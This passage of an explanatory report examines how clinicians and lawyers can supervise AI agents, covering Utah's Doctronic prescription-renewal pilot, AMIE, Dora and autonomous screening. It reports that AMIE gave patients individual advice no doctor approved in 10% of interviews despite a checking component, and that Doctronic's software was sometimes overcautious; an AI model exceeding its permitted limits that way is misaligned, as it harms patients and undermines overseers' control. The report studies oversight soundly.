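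A doctor reviewing these steps one at a time might approve all of them. Liu and Liu therefore propose a ledger in which the test stays open, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone reviews a result for the right patient. Separate software would check the deadlines, and the agent could not close the entry itself.

The time an error takes to cause harm limits how long the agent can run unsupervised. Liu and Liu want the agent's authority to narrow or stop automatically while staff still have time to detect the problem, work out what happened and intervene. Suppose a wrong warfarin dose could cause serious bleeding after five days, and the clinic needs a day to review the case, a day to reach the patient and a day to get a test result. The agent would have to hand the case back by the end of the second day. Liu and Liu also warn against letting a good result on one measure offset a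 bad one on another. For example, a patient in stable health is still at risk if nobody can reach them. They present this as a proposal, and the thresholds still need testing.

A task meets the criterion of clear escalation signs if the software can tell which cases need a person. Agents may be much better at finishing a task than at judging its urgency. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark, PatientAgentBench, on which agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage. A clinic that measured only completed calls would miss the poor triage of the weakest agents.

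Finally, waiting for a clinician may do harm. In the earlier cost example, where the average harm per error was $50,000, prior approval was cheaper when waiting cost $5 a case, but supervision would be cheaper if waiting cost more than $57.50. This criterion often conflicts with severity. In intensive care, for example, both delays and mistakes made without prior approval can do the most damage. Thongprayoon and colleagues note that acute kidney injury allows little time for treatment, but they also suggest that intensive care may need stricter approval rules than the routine monitoring of chronic disease.

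### Where clinical authors draw the line

Three of these proposals are detailed enough to compare. The most conservative, *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* (Miura, Takahashi and Kubota, 2026), would have advanced practice nurses review AI output in primary care before it reaches doctors or patients.

| Task | Miura and colleagues | Thongprayoon and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send education material from an approved template | A nurse reviews every message | Software may contact patients within a protocol that clinicians set | Software may send it, with a log and a way for clinicians to override |
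| Point out an overdue blood test | Advice only; the physician decides | Software may do it automatically | A clinician confirms |
| Change a drug or dose | An authorised prescriber reviews every change | A clinician confirms or decides, depending on the risk | A clinician stays in the loop |
| Diagnose | The physician decides | The clinician decides | A clinician stays in the loop |
| Place an order | Only a physician may authorise it | Software may draft it for review | Depends on the risk of the action |

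All three proposals require prior approval for diagnosis and changes of medication, as does Bignami and colleagues' proposal for tiers of oversight. They disagree about much less dangerous tasks. The disagreement in the first row is real, since under two of the proposals a patient could receive a message that no person had read. The second row is less of a conflict than it appears, because a reminder to a clinician affects nobody until the clinician acts on it.

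Miura and colleagues argue for reviewing every message mainly because mistakes are hard to spot in fluent text. They call the work of checking it a "verification tax" and recommend giving reviewers protected time. The difficulty of checking is a good reason for protected time, but a weaker one for reviewing every message, because dangerous errors would also be hard for the nurse to find. It may be more effective to restrict the software to approved templates, where there is less to get wrong, and have the nurse focus on messages that describe symptoms.

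Their other reason is that language models are not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously, and they cite a 2024 evaluation as support. Models have improved greatly since then, so that evaluation is weak evidence about current ones. Even with better models, though, it is still necessary to establish how a particular service handles a particular clinic's patients.

None of the three proposals reports a test of where to draw the line between supervision and case-by-case approval. Zhu and colleagues say theirs is conceptual, Miura and colleagues wrote a commentary, and Thongprayoon and colleagues wrote a roadmap. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) observes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as systems become more autonomous. Regulators have authorised a few systems that diagnose or treat without prior approval of each decision,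 and these provide better evidence than the proposals.

### When does a person enter?

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case in which waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. The system reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjusts the pump's background dose by itself. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or over, to such a system or to a sensor with an ordinary pump. Over six months, time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other group. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after the tube assembly delivering the insulin failed.

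The patient supervises the system here, wearing the device, hearing its alarms and eating sugar if glucose falls too low. By telling the system about meals, the patient also helps decide what are usually the largest doses. Each automatic adjustment is small, and the sensor soon shows its effect. The software is a control algorithm with a narrow range of outputs, so its success is weak evidence that a language model could safely adjust insulin.

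Software can diagnose diabetic eye disease during screening without a clinician checking the images first. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested one such system, IDx-DR, at ten primary care sites, enrolling 900 people and analysing 819. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it.

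The software therefore missed about one in eight patients who needed referral. Missing that many heart attacks would be unacceptable, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so next year's photograph offers another chance to find it. Without autonomous screening, patients often get no eye examination at all. In the ACCESS trial (2024), 164 young people with diabetes were offered either autonomous screening at a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Even if specialists missed nothing, they would find far less disease by examining 22% of patients than the software would by examining everyone and detecting 87% of cases. The participants were younger than the adults for whom the FDA authorised IDx-DR and had less eye disease, so the trial is better evidence about access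 than about accuracy.

Autonomous reporting of chest X-rays covers only images that the software classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink, a product of this kind, on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. A panel of chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal. The software classified 130 X-rays as normal with high confidence, but ten of them were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

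So about one in 13 automatic reports would have been wrong, although the radiologists' original reports missed a much larger share of the abnormal X-rays than the software did. The error rate depends heavily on who gets an X-ray. In this sample, 72% of X-rays were abnormal. If only 20% had been, with the same detection rates, about one in 120 automatic reports would have been wrong, and the software would have reported 23% of X-rays instead of under 9%. A health service could therefore make autonomous reporting considerably safer by limiting it to healthier patients, without changing the software.

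The person's role is different again in MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read only those with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the others with the software's marks available. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this reduced the number of readings by 44% and increased cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with a similar rate of false alarms.

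Detecting more cancers may not benefit women if the additional cancers would never have caused harm, so the rate of cancers that appear between screenings is also important. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which met the trial's test for being no worse. A radiologist read every mammogram before the woman received a result, so MASAI did not test autonomous AI, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for it. The only step the software performed without approval was assigning each mammogram to one or two radiologists.

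AI telephone calls are closest to the on-the-loop service a clinic might run with a language model. Meinert and colleagues (2024) studied Dora, an automated caller that asks patients about symptoms three weeks after cataract surgery. An eye doctor listened to each call live and decided independently whether the patient needed further review. Among 202 patients at two British hospitals, Dora identified 94% of those the doctor wanted to review and 86% of those the doctor would discharge. It completed 195 calls without help. Dora would have discharged four patients the doctor wanted to review, but staff called them back and found that none needed further review.

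Dora would have discharged 117 of the 202 patients and passed the other 85 to a clinician. That would usefully reduce work but is far from full automation. Because the calls were supervised live, the study can't show how quickly staff would find a mistake if they reviewed calls the next day.

| System | When a person enters | What limits the harm | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | The patient supervises continuously and announces meals | Small doses, frequent measurements and alarms | The FDA authorised the system in the 2019 trial that December |
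| Diabetic eye screening | After a referral or an unusable photograph | Slow disease and yearly screening | The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 |
| Normal chest X-rays | Before the report, unless the software is confident the image is normal | A narrow category and a strict confidence threshold | ChestLink gained European certification in 2022 |
| Breast screening in MASAI | Before every result | At least one radiologist reads each mammogram | The software has European certification and FDA clearance as an aid to radiologists |
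| Calls after cataract surgery | Live in the study; after escalation in routine use | A fixed set of symptoms and a low threshold for passing patients on | Dora is a registered medical device in the UK |

These systems weaken the case for always requiring prior approval for diagnosis and treatment, but they support a narrower rule. Each makes one kind of decision for a defined group of patients and has a built-in way to bring in a person. A renewal agent for one blood pressure drug, limited to stable patients with recent test results, would be fairly similar, but an agent that managed all of a patient's medicines would not.

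### Conversational diagnosis with a doctor's approval

Open-ended diagnosis has no such narrow limits, because a patient may mention any symptom. Google researchers have tested a conversational system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with doctors supervising it in two ways.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a diagnostic AI that interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice and can have the reply rewritten up to three times. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads the conversation and the drafts, edits the drafts, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

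The researchers call this "asynchronous oversight" because the doctor need not be present during the interview. The interview runs without approval, but the doctor is still in the loop for the diagnosis.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each repeated with AMIE, with a less experienced doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. AMIE and the clinicians worked under the same ban on advice, and the reviewing doctors did not know who had conducted each interview. The reviewers accepted the drafted message, often after edits, in 93.3% of AMIE's cases. Reviewing took about 40% less time than doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. If that held in practice, a doctor could handle five patients in the time that three now take. However, the comparison is between two separate studies, and text consultations are probably slower than spoken ones.

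The benefit of the doctors' review is less clear. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Doctors often added advice about when to seek more urgent care, which could be valuable, and they also removed invented details. But independent physicians judged the final decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and their most common objection was to the editing. The study contained no planted errors, so it gives no detection rate to compare with those in the automation bias experiments.

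During the interviews, AMIE broke the ban on individual advice in 10% of cases, despite the second component, and gave patients advice that no doctor had approved. It also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, although the two human groups asked about even fewer (40% and 52%). A doctor who later reads a tidy note may not notice that the patient was never asked about a warning sign such as chest pain.

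*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred patients completed a text conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses before their own doctor had seen them. A doctor watched each conversation live by video link and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or might come to harm. Afterwards, the supervising doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

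The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. By the rule of three explained earlier, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had already excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Partway through, the researchers switched to a faster model to reduce delays, so they observed each model in only about 50 conversations, which raises the limit for either model alone to about 6%.

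Supervisors did speak up in three conversations. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency condition, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's error in treating the patient's past surgery as upcoming. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, for which a review several days later could be too late.

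The appointment would not have been a dependable safeguard either. The clinic sent each patient's doctor or nurse practitioner the conversation and a summary, but in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, these clinicians said they had no chance to review them. Some clinicians who did not answer the survey may not have read them either.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. These results are encouraging for using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but they do not support removing the appointment. Live supervision by one doctor per conversation also saves no doctor's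 time. To save time, a clinic would have to show that later review, or supervision of several conversations at once, catches the cases in which these supervisors spoke up.

### How to evaluate a supervised service

Poursoltan and colleagues explain what such a clinic would need to measure. For an AI system that talks to patients, they suggest using recordings or transcripts, the system's actions and escalations, the human follow-up each case required, and what happened to the patient. They are mainly concerned with whether the escalation conditions identify the conversations that need a clinician, and whether later review finds the failures in time.

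Missed escalations are the hardest errors to count because staff don't usually review the calls that an AI doesn't escalate. Suppose an AI caller makes 1,000 calls in a month and escalates 40, of which 30 needed a clinician. Staff then review a random 100 of the other 960 calls and find one that should have been escalated. That suggests the system missed about ten cases and caught roughly three-quarters of the patients who needed help. But with only one missed case in a sample of 100, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from almost no missed cases to about 52, and at 52 the system would have caught just over a third of those patients.

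The clinic should count delayed escalations separately. If a patient mentions chest pain in the first minute and the system alerts a nurse only after finishing a ten-minute questionnaire, a log that records only whether the system escalated will show a success. The clinic should measure the time from the first warning sign to a person's response, because an alert may sit unread.

Time to correction is the time between the system's mistaken action and someone correcting it. It is useful only when compared with the time to harm. Two days may be soon enough to correct a wrong appointment, but two hours may be too long for a wrong insulin instruction. A clinic could therefore report the share of the errors reviewers find that they find in time to prevent harm. If reviewers find 20 errors and can still prevent the harm in 12, the figure is 60%. This figure excludes errors that reviewers never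 find, so the clinic also has to estimate how many they miss.

Whether the service is worth running depends on how much work is left for clinicians. Of Dora's 202 patients, 85 would each have needed some of a clinician's time. If each took twice as long as an ordinary follow-up call, perhaps because Dora had already handled the simple cases, the service would have saved only about 16% of the work, before counting any sample reviews.

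Even good measurements can mislead when the software changes what happens to patients. Suppose a model flags 100 people after they leave hospital, 40 of whom would be readmitted without help. Staff or software calls all 100, and the calls prevent half of those readmissions. Only 20 people now return to hospital, so the model appears to have become much less accurate, although the service is working. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure might retrain the model or switch it off.

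Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons where possible. Otherwise, a hospital could introduce the service in some departments before others, or compare patients just above and just below the score that triggers a call.

### What happens after launch?

Few published studies seem to describe this kind of oversight. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news article by a physician, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The researchers responded with a six-point checklist covering governance from design to maintenance. The article does not name the review.

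The article's headline claims much more than this finding supports. Yesil writes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but researchers often write about how they built and tested a system, and may not mention the hospital committee that later monitors it. If a third of hospitals had formal clinician oversight and half of those mentioned it in their studies, there would still be an 11% chance that none of 12 studies reported it. The finding is therefore only modest evidence that oversight is rare, though it is good evidence that reporting is poor.

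Because of poor reporting, a hospital that wants to supervise an AI caller cannot learn from others how many calls to sample, how often reviewers found mistakes or what made someone stop the system. The 12 studies may also cover software that only advises clinicians. A doctor would still see each of that software's recommendations, even if no one formally oversaw the system as a whole.

Evidence of how AI devices affect patients' health is also scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Many of these devices make measurements or improve images, and a trial of death rates would be excessive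 for them. But a device that acts before anyone checks it needs stronger evidence, because its mistakes can affect the patient before a clinician can catch them.

There is even less evidence on AI agents. In a brief review, Ardic (2026) found that it consists largely of technical tests, early demonstrations and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective study in routine care. A clinic that lets an agent act under supervision today will have to gather much of the evidence from its own patients while the agent is acting on them. This is a strong reason to run the agent silently first, then start with one drug or type of call.

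## What does Utah's prescription renewal pilot show?

Utah's pilot is the best-known attempt to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. But in every result the state has published, a doctor approved each renewal first, so the pilot has so far tested in-the-loop control. It is still worth studying because the plan for moving to on-the-loop supervision is public and doctors have challenged it in detail.

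Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company to learn whether the rules should change. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. The prescription renewal service opened in January 2026 and covered 192 drugs. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

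### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list. The patient opens a free account, and an outside company verifies their identity, which also stops anyone from using several accounts to get extra supplies. Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.

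The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then compares the name on the label with the patient's verified identity. If it can't read the label or the names don't match, it stops and offers an e-mail address for technical support. Otherwise it queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

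Next, the software asks how the patient takes the drug and for what condition, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests required for the drug. It also checks allergies and other medicines. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It must escalate if the case is too complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing a complication.

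The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Doctronic also excluded injections. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

Patients must consent to the service and can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic must identify each AI renewal to the pharmacist, who can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. This is a useful safeguard, since the pharmacist is the last person who can withhold the drug. But the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to tell the doctor who first prescribed the drug, even though that doctor may be the only person who knows that the patient should have stopped taking it.

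The weakest part of the process is how little information the software has about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts the Surescripts "fill record" with a full health record, which might show kidney results, blood pressure readings or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may not know it, in which case the software's questions would not reveal it. The clinic in the earlier examples had the latest kidney result on screen, but Doctronic's software may have only the patient's word that a test took place.

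The Office considered making the full record compulsory, but instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. Its main reason was that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, for which the Office calls kidney results relevant in its own memorandum, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood test. In the same memorandum, the Office also proposes requiring blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for blood thinners such as apixaban.

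### From approval to sampling

The agreement has three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients or renewals | When a doctor reviews | Position of the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | In the loop |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | After the renewal, in every case | On the loop |
| Three | All later renewals | Monthly, for 5–10% of renewals | On the loop |

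In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall results every year.

The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two, so the intervention window may have closed by the time a doctor looks at a renewal. State officials later wrote that the review must come "soon after" the prescription, which is still vague. In phase three, at least nine in ten renewals would get no review unless the patient or pharmacist questioned them.

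The original test for leaving phase one was weak because it required only 250 patients across 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even 250 renewals without an error would show only that the overall error rate was probably below 1.2%, and would show far less about any one drug. Blood thinners could have reached phase two on the basis of allergy tablet renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the test. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, as it stood on 24 October 2026, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, Doctronic needs 2,250 prescriptions to move them all to phase two.

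The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't specify how often they must agree before doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

The review requirement for phase two is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase, but the agreement requires a doctor to review every case. The Office's list of changes to the agreement doesn't include this reduction. The state should clear this up before phase two starts, because a 10% sample would leave most wrong renewals unexamined.

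Doctronic's own monitoring software works alongside the doctors in all phases. A language model evaluates every patient conversation for quality and safety. Other checks alert a doctor to advice that departs from medical guidelines, dangerous drug interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. Evaluating every conversation covers far more cases than a 5–10% sample, but a model that evaluates the conversation can't detect a kidney problem that the patient never mentioned. The agreement also sets no accuracy target for the model.

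### The first five months

Utah published the pilot's first data in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. The table converts these figures to cases per 100 requests.

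| What the software did | What the doctor concluded | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a renewal | A renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended a renewal | More information was needed | 6 |
| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | The software was overly cautious | 9 |

The second row is the most important for safety, because in phase two the software would have sent those six renewals to the pharmacy. The doctors wanted more information of a kind that a pharmacy record lacks, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable, so the renewals were not necessarily wrong.

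Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. The 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 84% to 95% if doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and from about 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

The same data also give a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first wanted more information, and in most of them thought the request unnecessary. Because accepted renewals got no second review, this procedure could raise the rate of agreement with the software but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the accepted renewals and objected to one in twenty, both doctors would have accepted about 86% of all renewals. The 97% figure is better evidence that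 doctors disagree with one another than that they agree with the software, so 91% is the fairer summary.

### What agreement between doctors and software leaves out

The doctors who reviewed these cases work with Doctronic, so they may have had reason to want the pilot to succeed. They were also reviewing renewals that the software had already recommended, which can cause automation bias. The evidence would be better if doctors decided each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

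A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. Suppose three patients in 100 have a kidney problem that neither the conversation nor the pharmacy record reveals. The software and the doctor could agree on all 100 renewals, a concordance of 100%, and those three patients would still receive a drug that might harm them.

In the slides *Healthcare AI*, Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, since no system could agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree among themselves. But it doesn't show that the renewals were right, because two doctors missing the same information will tend to make the same mistake.

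Someone would have to follow patients for months, and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, to learn what happens to them. The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm it learns of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement between the software and a doctor, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". These results are mildly reassuring, but Doctronic may not learn of every harm. For example, a patient who faints from low blood pressure may go to a hospital where staff don't know about Doctronic. A doctor had also approved every renewal, so the results don't show how safe the software would be on its own.

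According to the same page, an outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office concluded that existing safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits block controlled substances.

Doctronic probably has a financial incentive to escalate fewer renewals, because every escalated case takes up a doctor's time, which Doctronic presumably pays for. The Office says in its FAQ that it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but that is hard to believe here. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors found it overcautious. The Office welcomes overcaution for now and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. Utah should have independent doctors judge which escalations were unnecessary before Doctronic loosens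 the conditions for approval.

### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The letter is dated 20 April 2026, although *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) places it in March.

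The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The doctor's review is a good reason during phase one, but it no longer applies once phase two begins, which is when the board's objection matters most.

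The board's account of refills also describes an ideal more than ordinary practice. The Office points out in its memorandum that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist can already issue an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. But careless review elsewhere is a weak defence of automated renewal, since software can repeat one mistake across many patients. The Office also concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor meets the patient, whereas Doctronic's software exchanges text with someone whose long-term illness makes past records especially useful.

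The state's best argument for the pilot is poor access to care. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Some of them would run out of tablets without an AI renewal. The Office also cites an estimate that links missed medication to 125,000 American deaths a year, but the pilot could prevent only a small part of those. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Poor access is a strong reason to run the pilot, but at three months the Office itself had no robust evidence of benefit.

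The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a narrower demand than the board. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. That would allow phase one to continue, but phase one can't show how well later review works. Doctronic could gather some of that evidence at low risk by holding each renewal overnight, having doctors review it the next morning as they would in phase two, and counting the errors they catch.

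The criticism changed the pilot. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. It also proposed that the software ask patients on three blood-thinning drugs about bleeding before each renewal and escalate if they report any, with a compulsory doctor's visit at about 90 days. Flecainide is no longer on the list, and neither is butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. The Office's published list of contract changes doesn't include the proposed checks for blood thinners. The board and the Office now have a joint working group.

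### Whose name is on the prescription?

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, sees merit in the pilot's early review by doctors, automatic escalation and ban on using patients' data for other purposes, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of her commentary. But she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she adds that courts haven't settled such questions, mostly because nobody has brought these cases before them.

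Each renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name. The contract leaves patients free to sue, but the state has agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the software and serves only as the named prescriber. The waiver applies only if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who personally reviews and approves a renewal probably does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the waiver is likely to matter mainly from phase two onwards.

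The Office says in its FAQ that a licensed professional remains responsible and that licensing standards are "untouched". If the state has promised not to enforce those standards, this is true only in a narrow sense. From phase two, the name on the bottle could belong to a doctor who never saw the case and whom the state won't discipline for it. It is fair to protect the doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, but a patient who reads the name will reasonably assume that this doctor made the decision.

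Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against claims over AI errors or show that they can pay. An injured patient is therefore in a better position than when the service opened.

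Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would go further and create a licensing system for AI with common standards. Utah is considering a similar system as one long-term option, with a supervised "digital residency" before software operates more freely.

### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

In July 2026, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but that seems not to have happened. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, and the Office didn't report in its October FAQ that any group of medicines had advanced. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October, and the Office said it would have to decide whether to continue. As of December, there is no public evidence that phase two has begun or that the Office has extended the agreement.

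The state has started an independent evaluation but has published no findings from it. For now, the 91% and 97% figures are based on the judgement of the company's own doctors.

A second company, Legion Health, has a stricter agreement to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce compares the two programmes, which have the same basic design.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
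|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants |
| Exclusions | Controlled substances and injections | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
| Conditions that force escalation | Complexity, conflicting information, possible complications | Suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects |
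| Approval before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Above 98% |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% |

Legion's escalation conditions are easier to audit than "complexity", which depends more on how the software classifies the case. For example, an outsider can check whether a patient who mentioned pregnancy reached a clinician.

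The pass marks are demanding. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would produce about 22, and even a 97% rate would fall short. This comparison is rough because Legion may not count a request for more information as a disagreement. A high pass mark can also discourage objections if the reviewers work for the company, because a doctor who knows the limit is four has a reason not to record a fifth disagreement. Using an outside reviewer or planting errors for reviewers to catch would make a 98% agreement rate much more convincing.

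Mello also warned about "scope creep", in which people accept one use of AI and vendors then extend it with less scrutiny. Utah widened its programme in October 2026, when it approved three more pilots covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company, Nolla Health, may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs.

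Each new pilot has its own agreement and clinical review, and acne creams are less dangerous than many drugs on Doctronic's list, so Mello's description of an unexamined expansion doesn't quite fit. But Utah approved these pilots before it had published any results from a phase in which the software acted first, which is harder to defend.

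## Which parts of lawyers' work can run under supervision?

Utah has agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to have the software's prescription renewals issued under their name. Lawyers generally get no such protection and remain responsible for whatever their software produces. They can still let it act before they review its work in some tasks, most clearly in sorting documents for a lawsuit, where they can check a random sample to estimate how much the software missed. A lawyer must approve court filings, and a human decision-maker must approve any decision that binds the parties to a dispute.

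### Must a lawyer read every output?

Three professional duties matter most here. Competence requires a lawyer to work with reasonable knowledge, skill and care. Candour forbids misleading a court and requires the lawyer to correct false statements. Supervision requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that assistants' work meets the lawyer's own obligations. The American Bar Association writes model rules that nearly every US state has adopted in some form. In 2012 it changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of the supervision rule, which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

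In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied these duties to generative AI and concluded that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared those contracts with their summaries and found the summaries accurate. However, the ABA expects lawyers to check the analysis and citations in anything they submit to a court before they submit it.

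The contract example doesn't specify a sample size, which makes it easy to abuse. A lawyer who checks 50 contract summaries and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, so up to 30 summaries in a set of 500 could be wrong. That may be acceptable for a first look at a company's leases, but not if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

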